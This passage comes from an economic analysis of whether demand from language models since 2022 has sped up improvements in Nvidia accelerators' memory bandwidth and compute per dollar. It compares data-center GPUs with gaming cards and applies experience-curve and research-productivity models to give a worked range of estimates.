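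| End the data-center series with the B300 in 2025 | −4 |
| Rubin at 13 TB/s, Nvidia's first target | 4 |
| Rubin at 22 TB/s, its later target | 23 |
| Rubin at about 16 TB/s, as in the eight-GPU server | 12 |
| Gaming cards dated by month instead of year | 10 |
| RTX 5090 counted as the top gaming card of 2026 | 24 |
| Bandwidth per watt | −6 to 1 |
| Bandwidth per dollar, ending with the B300 | 15 |

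Some of these choices have no right answer, such as whether the Titan X or the GTX 1080 should represent gaming cards in 2016. Nvidia sold the Titan X for $1,200 without the GeForce name that its gaming cards normally carry. The GTX 1080 was the fastest 2016 card with that name. With the GTX 1080, gaming bandwidth grew 21 percent a year in both periods, so there is no acceleration to subtract.

Exact dates matter because the periods are so short. Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 in September 2022 and the RTX 5090 in January 2025, 2.3 years later. Counting that gap as three years makes gaming cards seem to have improved more slowly than they did.

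Nvidia's revisions of Rubin's bandwidth before launch are enough to move the estimate between 4 and 23 points.

The H100 affects the estimate more than any other chip because it ends one period and starts the next. A slower H100 lowers growth before 2022 and raises it afterward. With all six stack positions in use and pins at HBM3's top speed, the H100 would have had 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth. Growth would then have been 37 percent a year before 2022 and 41 percent after, and the estimate would be −5 points. This is an extreme case because the P100's memory also ran below its standard's limit. Raising both chips to their standards' limits gives an estimate of 3 points.

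Adjusting for power removes almost all of the effect. Annual growth in bandwidth per watt rose by 3 to 10 percentage points in data-center GPUs and by 9 points in gaming cards. Power limits increased in both groups. Rubin's is about three times the H100's, and the limit for top gaming cards went from 250 W in 2016 to 450 W in 2022 and 575 W in 2025.

The price adjustment is harder to trust. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for Rubin, so the series ends with the B300, which costs about $43,000. Epoch AI's comparison of the GB300 with the P100 implies that the P100 cost roughly $5,800 in 2016. For gaming cards, the calculation uses list prices of $1,200, $1,599 and $1,999. Adjusting for price changes the result for the series ending with the B300 from −4 points to 15.

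Nearly all of that swing comes from the H100's price. At $30,000, the H100 offered less bandwidth per dollar than the P100, so almost any successor would look like an acceleration. But $30,000 is Epoch AI's figure for 2023, after the surge had begun, and the "before" period should use a pre-surge price. If Nvidia would have charged about $23,000 without the surge, the price-adjusted estimate falls to zero.

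It isn't clear that researchers should adjust bandwidth for price or power, because doing so removes part of the effect demand could have. Buyers who urgently want bandwidth will pay more for a GPU and install liquid cooling for it, which is one way demand could raise bandwidth. The unadjusted figure better measures how much bandwidth buyers could get in one GPU, while the adjusted figures better measure how efficient the technology became.

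The clearest reason for doubt comes from a placebo test, which applies the same method to a date when nothing happened. A sound method should find an effect near zero there. The test in the table moves the break to 2020, using the A100 and the RTX 3090 (936 GB/s), and ends in 2022.

| | Growth per year, 2016–2020 | Growth per year, 2020–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center GPUs (P100, A100, H100) | 22% | 45% | 23 points |
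| Gaming cards (Titan X, RTX 3090, RTX 4090) | 18% | 4% | −14 points |
| Difference | | | more than 37 points |

Language models accounted for only a small part of Nvidia's sales then, so they can't plausibly explain a 37-point gap. The gap appeared because the H100 moved to a new type of HBM, while the RTX 4090 kept the same number of memory connections as the RTX 3090, with slightly faster pins. Ordinary differences in the timing of two product lines can therefore produce a larger "effect" than the one estimated for 2022.

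### Are gaming cards a fair comparison?

Even with more data, the estimate could be wrong, because demand from language models has probably affected gaming cards too. The estimate is too high if this demand has slowed improvements in gaming cards, and too low if it has sped them up.

The memory shortage has slowed upgrades to Nvidia's gaming cards. *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) describes upgraded cards that Nvidia has held back because of memory prices. They need 3 GB chips of GDDR7, the latest graphics memory, which reportedly cost two to three times as much as the 2 GB chips in existing cards. In November, *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia had scrapped one of these upgrades and gone back to the 16 GB model.

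Those cancellations mostly affect memory capacity, so they would distort a comparison of capacity more than this comparison of bandwidth. A delay to the whole next generation would matter more, and TechRadar's *'Nobody cares, nobody can afford it anyway'* covers a rumor that Nvidia has pushed that generation back to 2028. If the RTX 5090 is still the top gaming card at the end of 2027, gaming bandwidth will have grown only 12 percent a year since 2022, compared with 21 percent in the main calculation. That alone would add 9 points to the estimate, even if data-center GPUs had not improved any faster.

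The shortage also holds back AI chips, so it biases the comparison in both directions. If Nvidia chooses HBM4 for Rubin Ultra instead of the faster HBM4E, the next data-center figure will be lower too.

The end of Ethereum mining also complicates the comparison. It came shortly before ChatGPT's release, so gaming cards lost a group of buyers who needed high memory bandwidth at almost the same time that data-center GPUs gained one. Difference-in-differences can't separate the effects of these two events. This would make the effect of language models look larger than it was, though the bias is probably small because Nvidia seems to have designed little for miners.

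Shared technology has the opposite effect. Nvidia's gaming cards can use engineering that AI customers paid for, and some people buy those cards to run language models at home. The RTX 5090 got much of its extra bandwidth from a wider memory connection, which suits language models as well as games. If AI demand contributed to the decision to widen it, the 8 points of acceleration in gaming cards include some of the effect that the calculation is meant to isolate.

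A chip can also move from one group to another. Schilling reported that Rubin CPX switched from GDDR7 to HBM4 before it went on sale, so a study that sorted chips by memory type would have had to reclassify it.

The estimate is also too low if Nvidia was already designing for future AI customers before 2022. Doing so would have raised growth in the earlier period and made the acceleration afterward look smaller.

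These biases could add up to a large error in either direction, and nobody has measured most of them. A larger sample would reduce the effect of quirks in individual chips. Epoch AI's accelerator database is free to download, but it includes only hardware used for machine learning or clearly made for it, so a researcher would have to find the comparison chips elsewhere.

Even a complete list of chips would contain less information than its length suggests, because chips that share a design usually share a memory standard. The 47 GPUs with HBM in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data come from only a handful of designs. Since 2022, Nvidia has introduced two new data-center designs, Blackwell and Rubin, and one new generation of gaming cards. If Nvidia's roadmap holds and the rumor about gaming cards is right, data-center chips and gaming cards will each gain one more design by the end of 2028.

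## How much extra progress does extra demand produce?

Demand from language models has probably added between 3 and 25 percentage points a year to the growth in computing power per dollar since the end of 2022. Without it, the accelerators on sale at the end of 2026 would be between a few months and a little over three years behind on that measure. The range is wide because nobody has measured how much the cost of accelerators depends on the number sold or the money spent on research.

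Larger orders could lead to better chips by giving manufacturers more practice, funding more research, and making the market worth more to the companies competing in it. Comparing trends before and after 2022 can't show how demand improves chips, but economists have estimated formulas for all three effects, mostly from other products such as warplanes, medicines and PC processors.

### Practice lowers costs

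An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the total number ever made. Its usual form is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who proposed it for airplanes in 1936:

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b)

Z is cumulative output, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly unit cost falls as Z grows. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent, and a tenfold increase in cumulative output roughly halves unit cost.

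Ordinary memory chips are the closest well-studied product to HBM. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) tracked quarterly shipments from 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. The learning rate averaged 20 percent and ranged from 10 to 27 percent across generations. Much of the learning was in yield. As many as 90 percent of units could be faulty early in a chip's life, and with practice that could fall below 10 percent, which cuts the cost of a working chip to about a ninth without changing the design. HBM leaves similar room for learning because one bad joint can ruin a stack.

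Irwin and Klenow had data on prices but not on costs, so they inferred one from the other:

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 is their assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. By this formula, a company with 18 percent of the market has a marginal cost 10 percent below its price. As competitors enter and shares shrink, the gap narrows, so the method attributes part of the fall in prices to competition rather than to learning. The cost in the formula is the current cost of making a chip minus the future savings from the experience gained by making it, so it can make sense for a company to sell a new chip for less than it currently costs to make.

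Irwin and Klenow found that little of this experience carried over from one generation of memory to the next. They found an effect in only two of seven generations, and it was weak in both. If HBM behaves the same way, heavy orders for HBM3e made HBM3e cheaper but did much less to lower the cost of HBM4. An experience curve that adds up output across generations will then overstate the effect of demand.

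### Why a good fit can mislead

Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs can cause rising output as well as the other way round. A model by the economist William Nordhaus, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, adapt, gives the size of the error. If output and costs both change at steady rates, someone who fits Wright's law to the data will find:

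apparent b = (a + b × d) ÷ (a × e + d)

Here *d* is the yearly growth in demand at constant prices, *e* is the sensitivity of demand to price, and *a* is the yearly fall in cost from causes unrelated to output, such as better machines from outside the industry.

Suppose practice has no effect on costs, so the true *b* is zero. Costs fall at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year for other reasons, demand grows 10 percent a year at constant prices, and *e* is 1.8. Output then grows at a rate of 64 percent a year (0.30 × 1.8 + 0.10) and doubles every 1.1 years, and costs fall 28 percent with each doubling. The data fit Wright's law perfectly, with a learning rate of 28 percent, even though practice did not lower costs.

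By coincidence, analysts for years also quoted a 28 percent learning rate for semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 *Business Week* article and a 1979 government study of prices between 1964 and 1975. The study compared average prices with total output and controlled for nothing else. Later work that Irwin and Klenow cited found no significant learning in the same kind of memory chip after allowing for time and current output.

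Adding time to the formula usually doesn't solve the problem. When output grows steadily, the logarithm of cumulative output is almost a straight line over time, so no statistical method can reliably separate its effect from that of time.

### Evidence from wartime factories

The Second World War offers a way around this. The US government bought weapons because it needed them at the front, largely regardless of price, and output rose and fell with the fighting. Ford's production of one armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labor needed for each car kept falling. Lafond and colleagues could therefore separate experience from time:

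cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms and t is time.

| Data | Cost reduction per doubling of output | Share of the total decline due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices for branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

The learning rates in the table come from their estimates of b. On average, experience and time mattered about equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. This is good evidence that demand can lower costs, but also that a simple experience curve overstates its effect.

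The contract-price result is the least secure. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, though the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the original. They also had no monthly data on research spending. Wartime factories mostly built fixed designs, while an accelerator company changes its design every year or two, so the results apply better to making a given HBM stack cheaply than to inventing the next one.

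Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, looked more closely at aircraft plants. The military favored efficient plants, so a link between a plant's orders and its efficiency could not be attributed to demand alone. Ilzetzki instead estimated the effect of demand using the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, because when the military needed more bombers, every bomber plant got more orders regardless of its efficiency. Productivity in the average plant rose about a third of a percent for each extra percent of demand.

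Wartime aircraft plants that were already running close to capacity improved 60 to 100 percent more in the following year than plants with room to spare. The busier plants adopted production lines, gave more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism in check. HBM factories are also short of capacity, so their managers have a similar reason to find improvements. But many aircraft plants were building planes almost by hand when the war began, so they had larger savings available than a modern memory factory does.

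### More research, with diminishing returns

Demand can also speed up progress by paying for research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of any technology into two factors:

growth rate = research effort × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a computer chip grew at a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. It measures research effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wages of skilled workers. Effort rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so each unit of research contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

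In the model that Bloom and colleagues use to explain this, every improvement makes the next one harder to find. An exponent, β, sets how much harder, and steady growth then requires:

growth rate of the technology = growth rate of research effort ÷ β

For chips they estimate β at 0.2, the lowest of any technology for which they report it. Each doubling of research effort therefore goes with about five doublings in the number of transistors. Progress would also fade slowly if research stopped growing. After one more doubling of transistors, the same researchers would produce growth of about 30 percent a year instead of 35. Growth would halve only after five doublings.

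*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated a similar relationship for FLOP/s per dollar. It measured all the money ever spent on hardware research instead of one year's effort. Each doubling of that total gave about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. The total had recently grown about 5 percent a year, which implies that FLOP/s per dollar grew about 25 percent a year.

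Cumulative research spending has built up over decades, so its growth responds slowly to a surge in annual spending. In Davidson's example, growth in annual spending jumps from 5 to 17 percent, but growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10 percent. By this reasoning, most of the benefit from research funded by demand for language models since 2023 is still to come.

The two fives are based on different measures of progress, so they don't confirm each other. Each also depends on which research is counted. Under the narrowest industry-wide definition that Bloom and colleagues tried, research effort rose eightfold, which implies about seven doublings of transistors per doubling of research. Under the broadest, it rose 26-fold, which implies between four and five doublings. Intel's own research rose 347-fold, which implies fewer than three.

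Both estimates also share the main weakness of experience curves. Research budgets and chip performance rose together for decades, and successful chips earn the profits that pay for research, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress the spending caused. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's analysis, describes its investment estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

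### Larger markets and simulated markets

Another approach skips the mechanism and asks how innovation responds to expected sales:

number of new products = k × (market size)^e

The exponent e is an elasticity, the percentage change in new products for each 1 percent change in the market, and k is a constant. The best-known study is Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), on medicines. As the American population aged, the markets for some drugs grew and others shrank, and drug companies could not have caused these changes. A 1 percent larger market led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs, including generic copies. Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used prices instead of market size and found a much weaker response. A 10 percent increase in energy prices led to about 3.5 percent more patenting in energy technology in the long run.

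These elasticities can't be extrapolated to a change as large as the one in AI. By Epoch AI's estimates, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. An elasticity of 4 would imply about 65,000 times as many new chip designs, while 0.35 would imply 2.6 times as many, which is at least possible. But a count of designs or patents doesn't measure how much better each one is, and Nvidia has responded to higher demand with a few large designs rather than many small ones.

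Economists can also simulate an industry and then remove part of it. Goettler and Gordon did this for PC processors in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011). They estimated how much buyers valued faster processors and how research increased processor speed. They then calculated the prices and research budgets that would earn each company the most over time, given what its competitor and customers would do. Finally, they removed AMD from the model and solved it again.

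Intel's processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster without AMD, although higher prices would have cost consumers about $12 billion a year. Processors last for years, so even a company with no competitors has to improve its products to persuade customers to replace the chips it has already sold them. The same is true of Nvidia, whose customers can keep running their old GPUs. Competition from AMD and Google therefore may not have sped Nvidia up.

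A simulation of the accelerator market would remove the language-model buyers and let Nvidia, its competitors and the memory makers choose new budgets and release dates. This would be the most complete way to answer the question, because prices, research and supply could all adjust together, but it would need data that companies keep secret. Siebert and Zulehner faced this problem with memory chips, where outsiders don't know how much each generation cost to develop. They inferred the cost from the companies' behavior, reasoning that a company has to earn back its research costs to stay in the market. These estimates assume that companies correctly foresee their profits, which is hard to defend for a surge in demand that surprised nearly everyone.

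### A worked range

The experience curve and the research model are simple enough that the example below can use them with public figures to estimate what computing power per dollar would have been at the end of 2026 if demand had not surged after ChatGPT's release. It assumes that actual growth continued through 2026 at Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent a year.

On an experience curve, the extra progress depends on how much more the industry has produced because of the surge. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to $355 billion of AI chips from 2023 to 2025, in 2025 dollars. Spending in 2026 is assumed to be double the $196 billion of 2025, since Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled over the year to October. Adding $20 billion for all sales before 2023, about twice Nvidia's data-center GPU revenue in 2022, brings the total to $767 billion.

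Without the surge, spending starts at $15 billion in 2023, the annual rate in the first quarter of that year. It then grows at 60, 25 or 0 percent a year. The formula compares the two totals, and any progress that comes with time alone cancels out:

gain from the surge = (actual total ÷ total without the surge)^b

The largest value of b is 0.32, which corresponds to Irwin and Klenow's average learning rate. The middle value is half that, because Lafond and colleagues credited experience with about half the decline in costs. The smallest, 0.055, is their estimate for the 523 military products.

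One input to the research model is the total ever spent on hardware research. The *Takeoff speeds report* put the chip industry's research spending at about $70 billion a year. If that spending made the total grow 5 percent a year, the total was about $1.4 trillion (70 ÷ 0.05). Without any surge, four more years at $75 billion a year would have brought it to $1.7 trillion by the end of 2026.

Company accounts give some idea of how much the surge in demand added to research spending. Nvidia spent $7.3 billion on research in fiscal 2023, which ended two months after ChatGPT's release, and $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025. By October 2026 its operating expenses were running at about $37 billion a year. If three quarters of that was research, and the increase was steady, Nvidia spent about $40 billion more on research over four years than it would have at the fiscal 2023 rate. Memory makers' research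 spending grew less at first. Micron's rose from $3.1 billion in fiscal 2022 to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2024.

Even the $40 billion may not all be due to the surge. Nvidia's research spending grew 38 percent a year between fiscal 2020 and 2023, faster than the 33 percent a year over the next two years. But it probably couldn't have kept that up without the surge, because its revenue had stopped growing in fiscal 2023. The example uses $40 billion as the smallest amount of extra research. The middle and largest amounts, $100 billion and $250 billion, are guesses that allow for other chip designers, memory makers and equipment companies.

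| | Small effect | Middle | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Yearly growth in spending without the surge | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| Experience exponent, b | 0.055 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Extra research, 2023–2026 | $40 billion | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| **Experience curve** | | | |
| Growth due to the surge, points per year | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| Delay without the surge | 0.2 years | 1.0 years | 3.3 years |
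| **Research model** | | | |
| Growth due to the surge, points per year | 4 | 10 | 23 |
| Delay without the surge | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | 3.0 years |

In the middle case, total spending without the surge would have been about $107 billion. The actual total is 7.2 times as large, and 7.2^0.16 is 1.37, so without the surge computing per dollar would have been 27 percent lower at the end of 2026. It would have grown 38 percent a year instead of 49 percent, and would have taken another year to reach the same level. Total research spending is $1.8 trillion instead of $1.7 trillion, which gives a similar factor of (1.8 ÷ 1.7)^5, or 1.33.

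Several of the inputs are guesses, and different guesses would have made the results differ more, so the close match between the methods isn't evidence that either is right. The two effects also shouldn't be added together, because experience curves attribute to output every improvement that tends to grow along with it, including improvements from research.

### What moves the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time from the middle case.

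| Change | Growth due to the surge, points per year |
|---|---|
| **Experience curve, middle case** | **11** |
| b of 0.055 | 4 |
| b of 0.32 | 22 |
| Other spending grows 60% a year | 9 |
| Other spending doesn't grow | 13 |
| **Research model, middle case** | **10** |
| $40 billion of extra research | 4 |
| $250 billion of extra research | 23 |
| 4.6 doublings per doubling of research | 9 |
| 7.3 doublings per doubling of research | 15 |
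| Research takes three years to reach products | under 1 |

In the experience curve, the estimate of extra progress depends far more on the learning rate than on how many accelerators other buyers would have wanted. A good measurement of how HBM and packaging costs respond to volume would narrow the range of estimates a lot, while better forecasts of other buyers' demand would hardly narrow it.

In the research model, the extra spending makes a large difference, but the delay between research and products can remove nearly all of it. With a three-year delay, only the extra research of 2023 could have influenced the chips of 2026, and if spending rose steadily, that was about a sixteenth of the four-year total. That delay is realistic for a new processor, but not for late changes such as memory speed. The model's estimates for 2026 are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, though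 this doesn't apply to later years.

Epoch AI's spending figures also show how easily an experience curve can appear to succeed. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, cumulative spending, including the $20 billion spent before 2023, rose 16-fold, and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. These increases imply a learning rate of 21 percent, almost exactly what Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips.

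The match disappears when the period is split in two. Up to the middle of 2024, cumulative spending more than quadrupled while performance per dollar hardly changed, which implies a learning rate of about 3 percent. From then until the end of 2025, the rate was nearly 40 percent. The rate rose because customers switched to Blackwell, which Nvidia had mostly designed before the surge, not because manufacturers began learning faster.

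### Lower costs and higher prices

These methods estimate how demand affects costs, not the prices buyers pay. The difference is especially large for memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated that the total bandwidth shipped has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2022. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost of bandwidth should have fallen by more than a third each year, but its price in Nvidia's GPUs fell only about 6 percent a year. The running total's late start is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

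Part of the explanation may be that HBM makers and Nvidia kept the savings. When supply can't keep up, extra demand raises prices while production experience lowers costs. If the surge had added 11 points a year to bandwidth per dollar, as in the middle case, bandwidth would have become slightly more expensive every year without the surge. More likely, the surge made each terabyte per second cheaper to produce and more profitable to sell, and buyers have so far received little of the saving.
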